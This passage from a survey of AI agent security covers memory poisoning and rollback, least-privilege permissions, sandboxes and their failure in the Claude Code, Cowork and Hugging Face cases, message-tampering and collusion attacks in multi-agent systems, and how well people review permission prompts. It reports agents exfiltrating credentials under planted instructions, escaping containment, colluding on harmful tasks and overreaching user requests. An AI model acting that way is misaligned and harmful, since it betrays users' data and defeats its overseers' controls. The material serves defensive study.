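*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that retrieves several related memories, compares the reasoning each one leads to, and treats disagreement as a warning sign. A second memory store keeps lessons from detected failures. The defence also aims to break a cycle in which the agent stores the result of one bad decision as a precedent for the next.

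Chu reports that the system stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%. These figures deserve some caution because they are second-hand, and Chu attributes the system to other researchers and describes it as a check before storage. Consensus also fails if most of the related entries are false. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus.

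Another option is to quarantine new information until other evidence supports it. SAGE-Mem, the system in *Before It Persists*, stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and don't conflict. This should help with claims that several sources can confirm, but it seems less suited to a supplier's new bank account, which may appear in only one email and will conflict with the old one.

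### Undoing a bad entry

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory, but it also deletes facts the agent still needs. In Motwani's tests without an attacker, Llama found every required detail when there was no defence, but under enforcement 4% of requests lacked a required detail. Expiry also wouldn't stop the MINJA attack if the attacker acted shortly before the victim.

Deleting an entry known to be bad may not remove its content, because the agent may have copied it elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that planted text had spread into new or rewritten entries in all five memory systems. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new skills from earlier ones, in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

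Provenance makes these copies easier to find. Motwani withdrew every malicious document at the end of each run. Between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved remained when there were no source labels, but none remained when there were. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate entries were also removed. Because the labels covered whole sessions, true facts saved in the same session as a planted item could have been lost too.

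Summaries can make this collateral damage severe, because a summary of a whole session depends on many turns, and deleting one bad turn can also erase a lot of good information from the others. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. Deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Scores on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the long summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones.

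An operator can instead restore a snapshot from before the attack. This doesn't require tracing each copy, but it discards legitimate learning since then and can bring back information that a user has asked the system to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback from the current memory $M_t$ to an earlier one $M_{t_0}$ to satisfy

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t,t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

Here $L$ is the memory the agent uses, and $P_t$ applies any deletions and access restrictions now in force. The operator also has to know when the bad entry arrived, which may be weeks before anyone notices the damage. Restoring memory doesn't reverse what the agent did in the meantime, so the company in Chu's example would still have to recover its $2,000.

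## Whether permissions and isolation limit the damage

Once planted text or a false memory has misled an agent, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Permissions determine which files, commands and services it may use. Isolation separates it from the rest of the computer and the network.

People who run agents often make three assumptions about these limits:

- The user's own permissions suit the agent.
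- A command that someone has approved is safe in every use.
- A sandbox has no way out other than the ones its designers intended.

### Three ways the limits failed

An agent with access to a developer's cloud keys might send them to a stranger, which the developer would not normally do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with instructions that looked like routine setup but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak however the model responded to the request.

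The second assumption failed in a vulnerability that Anthropic fixed in 2025. Claude Code asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran commands on a "safe" list without asking. One of these could send data out as a side effect of its normal function. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through that command.

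MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and lists getting untrusted text into the agent's context as a requirement for a reliable attack. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-55284*, 2025). Version 1.0.4 fixed the flaw, and Anthropic later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update, so current users are unaffected.

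The list considered only the command, but safety also depends on the command's arguments and on what the agent has already read. Even a good list works only if the program checks commands against it reliably. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) describes another Claude Code flaw from the same month, in which an error in interpreting commands let an untrusted command run without approval. Anthropic reports three more cases in which code ran before the program asked whether the user trusted the project folder.

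The third assumption failed in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine.

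### Least privilege for a task in ordinary language

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles for secure systems include least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. Zhang and colleagues apply such principles to agents and add that any extra permission should end as soon as the action that needed it is complete. Their design creates a new agent for each task, gives it only the data it needs and discards it afterwards.

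Deciding what access is necessary is hard when the task is a sentence such as "update the documentation". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a subagent receives. A policy can show the agent the right tools and still allow the wrong arguments. Updating the documentation, for example, requires a tool for editing files, but not permission to edit every file.

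Capabilities can express most of these limits. The table shows what a host program might issue for the documentation run.

| | Inherited account access | Capabilities for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Whatever the developer's stored token allows | Read issues in one repository |
| Reading files | Every file the developer can open, including saved keys | Read the project's source and documentation folders |
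| Changing files | Every file the developer can change | Create and edit pages in the documentation folder |
| Network | Any server | GitHub, through the issue tool only |
| Duration | As long as the account has access | One hour or until the task ends |
| Fresh approval | Only where the host program asks for it | Deleting a page, publishing, or writing to another folder |

With these capabilities, a planted issue could still lead the agent to put a false sentence in the documentation, but the agent couldn't get the developer's cloud keys from elsewhere on the disk. But if someone had left a key in the source folder, the agent could copy it into a page that the developer later publishes. Information-flow labels are better suited to that problem, because the capabilities permit each step on its own.

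The time limit also has a cost. A job that takes 70 minutes will stop before it finishes unless someone renews the permission.

### How Progent changes permissions during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, generate a policy for each task and adjust it as the agent learns more:

1. A language model turns the user's request and the list of tools into rules about which calls the agent may make. It hasn't yet seen any outside content.
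2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it then reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, a program for checking logical formulas, determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they do, someone or something must approve the update.

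If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An update that adds a permission needs approval even if it removes another. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs approval to expand the policy to reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. A planted request to forward the inbox would require another expansion.

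Both expansions would come from the text of an email. The solver can establish that each adds permissions but can't determine which is legitimate and which is malicious, so the approver has to decide.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, no updates | 2.5% |
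| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Most of the remaining successes on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

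The 1.0% result comes from a setting that accepts every expansion, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. The result mostly shows that GPT-4o wrote narrow policies and that the benchmark's attacks rarely misled it. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the policy updates, which raised the success rate only slightly. The guarantee should matter more when an attacker misleads the policy writer, provided the approver refuses the expansion.

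In AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that approvals would be infrequent. But a coding agent that discovers what it needs as it works could require more approvals.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent choose a different hotel, because the user had asked the agent to book a hotel. They also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the results are better evidence about restricting actions than about restricting what the agent reads.

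How an operator installs Progent also affects which tools it covers. As a proxy, it works without changes to the agent but misses built-in tools, which in a coding agent could include the shell. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step in Progent's current version addresses this unless the operator approves everything automatically.

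### Newer designs

Systems from 2026 attach more conditions to each permission. *SafeHarness* (2026) issues tokens that expire after a set time or number of uses, and sorts tools into five risk levels, from read-only to destructive. *ToolFence* (2026) creates capabilities from the user's task before the agent sees untrusted content. For example, it can permit the payment tool only for a specific recipient and amount.

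*AGENTCAP* (2026) ties a token to one session and one declared purpose, and can require the agent to have completed earlier steps. It also checks where important arguments came from. The purpose check seems weaker than the argument check, because a misled agent can declare any purpose that the policy permits. The argument check could stop a payment to an account number taken from a planted email, even when the agent is allowed to make payments.

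*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected effects of each call with what the user's authenticated request authorises. In 1,167 paired cases, this comparison produced most of the security improvement. A separate mechanism that can restore authorised calls blocked by mistake did the most to control refusals.

These designs are hard to rank because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. The paper recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

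### Translating a request into a policy

A reference monitor needs formal rules, but users and companies express most of their requirements in ordinary language. Language models can translate these requirements into rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys studies in which models produced valid syntax more than 90% of the time, including 96.1% on a benchmark of planning problems, but captured the intended meaning much less reliably.

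Suppose a developer tells an agent, "Update the documentation, but don't share anything sensitive." A model might translate this into permission to edit one folder and a ban on opening files that contain keys. A solver can prove that the agent never opens those files under this policy, but it can't determine whether the developer would consider a customer's name in an issue sensitive, because the request doesn't specify what counts as sensitive.

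*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the ideal standard. The request $N$ and the policy $P$ should agree about every action $a$ in every state $s$ that the system can reach:

$$\text{allowed}_N(a,s)=\text{allowed}_P(a,s).$$

The right side is definite, but the left side depends on how someone interprets the request. If a second model interprets it, that model can be wrong too. The paper therefore proposes narrower research goals, such as defining terms like "sensitive" for each deployment, restricting the language people use for requests, and limiting how far a translation can differ from its source.

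Partial checks still help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks whether every relevant requirement has at least one rule and looks for contradictions or surprising permissions. These checks could reveal that the model left out a requirement, but a complete and consistent policy with the wrong definition of "sensitive" could still pass.

Some of the most valuable rules need little translation. Hardly any documentation task requires cloud keys, so a company can write one rule against opening them and apply it to every task. Progent supports such fixed rules, and the policies that a model writes for particular tasks can't override them, so an error in translating a request would do less damage.

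### Rules at one level, enforcement at another

Even a correct policy may be hard to enforce, because software can check only files, commands and connections, while a rule such as "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what the data means.

| Where the check happens | What it can observe | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Everything a shell command will do once it runs |
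| Operating system | Files, processes and connections | Whether a file's contents are sensitive, and why the agent opened it |
| Network proxy | The destination and sometimes the contents | Whether the user wanted to send this data to this recipient |

Both Anthropic cases fit this pattern. Claude Code's designers wanted to control outgoing data but partly relied on a list of command names. Cowork checked only the destination address, although its designers wanted to keep files away from outsiders. The repaired proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

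CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes a related distinction between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and a separate authorisation check, which must determine what the agent may do there. Its example is a gym agent that was authorised to call a particular service but could act on anyone's reservations.

Conventional computers enforce permissions in layers. The operating system controls which files a browser can write, and the browser decides which cookies each website receives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents lack such intermediate layers because they turn a broad request directly into low-level actions. Operators therefore need several checks that together cover every route to a protected resource, since an agent blocked from sending a message with its email tool may still be able to send it from the shell.

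### What different sandboxes separate

Containers, lightweight virtual machines and WebAssembly differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the host. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory, files and devices.

| Type | What it isolates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The program's view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel |
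| Lightweight virtual machine | A separate kernel, memory and file system | The hardware, the software that runs virtual machines, and any folders or connections the host provides |
| WebAssembly | A module's memory, with outside access only through functions the host supplies | The program running the module, and the host's kernel |

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in containers with gVisor, which adds a layer between the code and the host's kernel. A virtual machine gives stronger separation but takes more resources to start and run. WebAssembly works well for small tools compiled for it, but less well for a general coding agent, which needs a shell and many existing programs.

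The choice of sandbox matters less if an operator configures it to allow too much access. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses features of the user's operating system. It allows reading, limits writing to the project and blocks the network by default. Since the agent can still read files, the network block prevents it from sending out any keys it finds. The sandbox also reduced approval prompts by 84%.

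In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. However, Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside it, partly because some needed to interact with other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine therefore isolates the code Claude writes but not those servers.

Deleting a sandbox after each task removes anything an attacker left inside it, but not a poisoned note in long-term memory stored elsewhere. Superuser, a publication of the foundation behind Kata Containers, promotes using Kata's lightweight virtual machines this way and giving each agent separate memory.

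All three types protect the host from the agent, but not the reverse. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) warns that a compromised cloud operator could read an agent's private data or change tool results. Special hardware can protect code and data even from the operator, but an agent running on it could still follow instructions in a hostile issue.

### Will capable models break out?

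A capable enough agent might find flaws in the software that confines it. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who concluded from experiments with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. A reader's comment quotes the tester as also finding that the agent crashed a machine running Firecracker, a virtual machine system built to offer fewer points of attack, but did not escape. The tester thought the agent might have escaped with more time.

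In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which was not a deliberate sandbox test, the agents also circumvented their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the protections only partly followed established principles. They did not check every relevant action, control every flow of information or limit permissions to what the task required. The failure therefore doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective.

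This diagnosis is reasonable but offers little reassurance. It is hard to disprove, because investigators could find an incompletely applied principle after almost any escape. An operator needs to know before an escape whether the protection is complete, and the paper acknowledges that this is difficult to establish when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The paper also argues that operators can tighten a policy without losing earlier protections, but this holds only while the enforcement software works correctly, and a capable agent may attack that software.

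Containment still makes most attacks much harder. An agent misled by a GitHub issue can't read a key outside its sandbox unless it first gets around the sandbox, which many agents can't do. A single sandbox isn't enough for models that can, so their operators should keep valuable credentials on separate systems, limit how long the agent runs and plan for one barrier to fail. OpenAI says it has since added network controls intended to stop one compromised workload or supporting service from providing unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks on its own.

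## Whether agents can trust messages from other agents

A sandbox can stop a coding agent from deleting a page on the company's website, but the agent may still be able to ask another agent to delete it. Systems with several agents usually rely on three assumptions about such requests:

- The message comes from the agent it names.
- That agent is not compromised.
- The delegated task carries only the authority its sender had.

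*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents often identify one another by role descriptions and the conversation so far, and that their messages typically lack cryptographic authentication. An attacker who can add text to the conversation may therefore be able to pose as another agent.

### How authority and data move

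| Arrangement | How work moves | Who sees the data | Where authority collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A lead agent divides the task among specialists | Results return to the lead agent | The lead agent, which directs the others |
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its result to the next | Later agents may see only the previous result | The agent that takes the final action |
| Peer | Agents discuss the task or hand it to one another | Often everyone | Any agent with a powerful tool, since every peer can ask it for help |

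Suppose the developer from the documentation run also wants the new pages published:

1. The developer asks the coding agent, which can edit the documentation folder but has no access to the website.
2. The coding agent reads the issues, one of which falsely claims that the security page is obsolete.
3. The coding agent asks a release agent to publish the new pages and remove the security page.
4. The release agent's token can publish or delete any page. It confirms that the request came from the coding agent and carries it out.

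The request gained wider permissions at the last step. Neither agent exceeded its own permissions, but together they deleted a page that the developer never mentioned and that the coding agent could not have deleted alone. The release agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It also never saw the issue, so it had little chance of noticing the problem. Nguyen and colleagues include both problems in their model-generated list of threats, which is not a record of incidents.

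### When an attacker alters messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who intercepts the messages sent to one agent. In this agent-in-the-middle (AiTM) attack, a separate language model reads those messages and sends instructions to the victim, revising them as the conversation continues. The attacker can't change the agents or any other messages.

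The table gives success rates for AutoGen, one of the two frameworks they tested, with GPT-4o as the agents' model.

| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Make the system refuse a biology question | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

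He et al. call the chain the most vulnerable arrangement. It had the highest attack success rate in 12 of their 16 comparisons, but in AutoGen its rate was far above the fully connected group's only when the attacker wanted to change an answer. Their explanation is that other agents can notice a wrong answer and object, whereas an extra function doesn't stop a program from working.

The victim's position mattered at least as much. In the fully connected group, intercepting messages to the third agent instead of the second raised the attack's success rate at changing answers from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the chain's rate.

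He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which agents play roles in a software company. The attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time in MetaGPT, whichever role they targeted. In ChatDev it never succeeded through the chief executive or product officer, but succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the technology officer or programmer. They attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase of work.

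All these rates apply only if the attacker can already read and replace messages. This is plausible when agents run on different servers and the attacker controls something between them, but it is much harder to do when all the agents run inside one well-protected program.

### When an agent collects private data

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured leaks between agents with a test called MAMA. One agent receives a private document, such as an adoption certificate, containing invented personal details, while the others receive only a general question on the same subject. One of the others is the attacker, which asks for details as if the task required them. The test runs for up to ten rounds. The leak rate is the share of personal details that appear in the attacker's final message or that another model can infer from it.

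These are the average leak rates for groups of six agents:

| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with an outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

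In Liu and colleagues' results, the model appears to affect leakage more than the arrangement of the agents does, although they call the arrangement the dominant factor. Replacing a fully connected group with a chain roughly halved Llama's leakage, while replacing Llama with GPT-4o in the fully connected group reduced leakage by more than four-fifths. For the two GPT models, the differences between arrangements are small and inconsistent.

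The chain's advantage with Llama comes from the distance between agents. When the first agent in the chain held the private document, an attacker next to it obtained 21.8% of the details, an attacker two places away 13.5%, and one at the far end 1.3%. Across the whole chain, neighbours leaked 22% to 28%, about as much as pairs in the fully connected group. A chain therefore protects data only if the operator can keep the agent holding it far from the agent an attacker is likely to control.

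Most of the leakage happened in about the first three rounds, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very low to help. Times and places leaked most easily, while social security and card numbers hardly leaked.

### Why chains look weak in one study and strong in the other

| | AiTM | MAMA |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The messages reaching one agent | One agent in the group |
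| What counts as success | The system's output changes as the attacker wants | Private details reach the attacker |
| How messages move in a chain | One way, through three agents | Both ways, among four to six agents |

In the AiTM chain, the last agent builds on a corrupted result and receives no other messages, so no other agent can correct the error. In the MAMA chain, a private detail reaches a distant attacker only if every agent in between repeats it, and any of them may leave it out. Having few connections between agents therefore makes false messages harder to correct but also makes private details less likely to spread.

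Therefore, no one arrangement is always safest. An operator worried about false results might add a reviewing agent that can see the original GitHub issues. But if the issues contained customers' personal data, that agent could leak it too.

### When agents themselves are dishonest

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 300 adversarial tasks in news, education, finance, healthcare and law, with 50 tasks for each of six attacks. Each system had four agents with simulated tools. Only three of the attacks involve a dishonest agent. In the "impersonation" attack, a user falsely claims authority, rather than one agent posing as another.

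The table averages the ten models' attack success rates in AutoGen.

| Attack | Lead agent | Fixed turns | Agents choose who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| User's false claim of authority | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Instructions planted in outside content | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| One agent produces false or disruptive output | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
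| Agents collude | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

A lead agent roughly halved the success of planted instructions but made little difference when one agent was disruptive. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that a lead agent is a single point of failure.

The low success rates for collusion are not good evidence that the models resist it, because they almost never refused. In nearly all the unsuccessful runs, the agents tried to complete the harmful task and failed. Several runs counted as failures because only one of the two colluding agents did its part.

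Kavathekar and colleagues report better safety scores in CrewAI, another framework, and attribute them to CrewAI assigning tasks to agents in advance. But for systems with a lead agent, the improvement depends on one model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.9 in CrewAI and 32.3 in AutoGen, while the other six models tested in both averaged about 30 in CrewAI and 31 in AutoGen.

The main results don't compare the multi-agent systems with a single agent doing the same tasks, so they can't show whether adding agents made the systems less secure. Only a minority of the studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail tested multi-agent systems.

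AiTM, MAMA and TAMAS are laboratory studies. MetaGPT and ChatDev are real programs, but the researchers ran them on test tasks. The models tested in these studies are also old by late 2026, and newer ones can do much better against fixed attacks, as GPT-5.5 did in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

### What identity and signatures can establish

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes giving every agent a unique identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The software around the model holds the credential and never passes it to the model, so planted text can't make the model reveal it.

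Two agents can use their credentials to set up an encrypted connection in which each proves its identity. But if a proxy ends that connection and opens a new one, the receiver can verify only the proxy. Signing each message avoids this problem because the signature travels with the message. An attacker could still resend an old signed message, so each message needs a short lifetime, a named recipient and a unique number that the receiver checks.

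Signatures would have blocked AiTM as tested, provided the victim rejected messages without a valid signature. They would not have stopped the attacker in MAMA or the dishonest agents in TAMAS, which were legitimate members of their groups and could have signed their own messages. They also would not have protected the security page, because the request really came from the coding agent.

*MIRROR* (2026) notes that managing keys across many separately run agents is a burden, and proposes sending each message by several routes and comparing the copies. This works only if an attacker can't control enough of the routes, and it doesn't protect against a compromised agent either.

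### Permissions that can only narrow

To stop authority from widening, a request can carry its own list of permitted actions. Let $D_k$ be the actions a request permits when it reaches agent $k$, and $P_k$ the actions that agent's own permissions allow. The rules are

$$D_{k+1} \subseteq D_k, \qquad \text{allowed}_k = D_k \cap P_k.$$

Each agent can remove actions from the list before passing the request on, but can't add any. In the example, the developer's original list would allow editing the documentation folder and publishing the edited pages. The release agent's own token would still allow it to delete any page, but the agent would refuse a request to do so because deletion isn't on the list.

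The release agent has to verify the list of authorised actions independently. If it relies on the coding agent's description, a misled coding agent can claim permissions the developer did not give. The developer also has to authorise publishing, either in the original grant or later.

### Shared memory

Agents that share a memory store can influence each other without sending messages, and so bypass controls on messages. If the coding agent saves a note that the security page is obsolete, the release agent may retrieve the note a month later and act on it.

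Operators can give each agent a separate memory, limit who can write to a shared one, and record where each entry came from. The record needs to include what the writer had read, because an honest coding agent could write a false note after reading false information. Separate memories would keep a release agent from retrieving that note, but they would also keep agents from learning from one another's work.

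The evidence on this risk is limited. Nguyen and colleagues list poisoned shared databases as a threat, but none of AiTM, MAMA and TAMAS tested an attack through a long-term store that several agents use.

### Agent2Agent and identity standards in late 2026

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for how agents find one another and hand over tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps. The announcement gives no measurements of how well these systems resist attack.

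Each A2A agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Developers can sign the card, which the foundation describes as a way to verify identity. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the foundation's website, makes the narrower claim that a signature shows whether someone has altered the card, and that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. Even a card with a valid signature can carry planted instructions, as a tool description can.

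A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation, and the request can travel back up the delegation chain to a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A2A messages also have no field naming the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. In the example, a policy check would have no "delete page" label to compare with a rule.

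AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in emphasising these gaps, but it also acknowledges limits in its product. The product lets administrators control which tools an agent may call, but it does not yet issue permissions that apply to one task and become narrower at each handover.

Official standards are also unfinished. Kasselman and colleagues' proposal was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft leaves out how to translate a task in ordinary language into the access an agent needs. According to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working group adopted the draft and has since replaced it with a new one.

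A February 2026 concept paper on agent identity from NIST, the US standards institute, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still using its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to invite comments that would help decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration.

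## Whether people and logs catch what goes wrong

When an agent pauses to request authorisation, a person usually makes the decision. That helps only if the person understands the action and has time to judge it. If they approve something harmful, the operator needs logs of the relevant events and a way to switch off the faulty component. In practice, the human review, the logs and the shutdown mechanism can each fail.

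### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 3 in 100 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

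An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

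Anthropic had a stake in this result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the gap is very large, and fatigue explains only part of it, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. People probably overstate their diligence, but judging by the last figure, dangerous prompts may get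 more attention than average.

Paying attention to an approval prompt doesn't help much if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

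Nguyen and colleagues include similar problems in their model-generated list of threats. An action described as "Schedule follow-up emails" could involve five tool calls, including one that queries 50,000 customer records. They also describe approval systems that let an action proceed if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could submit a request on a Friday and wait for the deadline to pass.

### A hundred prompts a day

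Suppose that each working day a developer receives 100 prompts, two of which are dangerous. Thinking about each prompt for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day.

Now suppose software forwards only the 10 riskiest-looking prompts each day and lets the other actions run. Over the week, it forwards nine of the 10 dangerous prompts.

| What the developer sees | Share of dangerous prompts they reject | Reading time per day | Dangerous actions stopped per week |
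|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 13.6%, the testers' average | 50 minutes | 1.4 of 10 |
| The 10 riskiest | 17%, the testers' early rate | 5 minutes | 1.5 of 10 |
| The 10 riskiest, with clear descriptions | 60%, assumed | 5 minutes | 5.4 of 10 |

If $f$ is the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer and $r$ is the share of those that the reviewer rejects, then

$$\text{share stopped} = f \times r.$$

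Asking less often lowers $f$, so it improves security only if $r$ rises by more. In this example, asking less often saves 45 minutes a day but stops few additional dangerous actions unless the prompts also become easier to judge.

### Asking less often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking users what an agent may do. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the user's request.

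| Design | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model sent only ten actions to users for approval, including all seven that overreached. These users still blocked no more of the overreaching actions than users who had to approve everything. This supports the suspicion that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough.

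The rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. For each of four kinds of action, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant later asked, they usually said yes, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some overreach was also arguably useful. For example, 88% of the people who approved every action separately let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

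Claude Code's automatic mode asks for approval much less often because a classifier makes most of the decisions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so neither can directly influence its decisions. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

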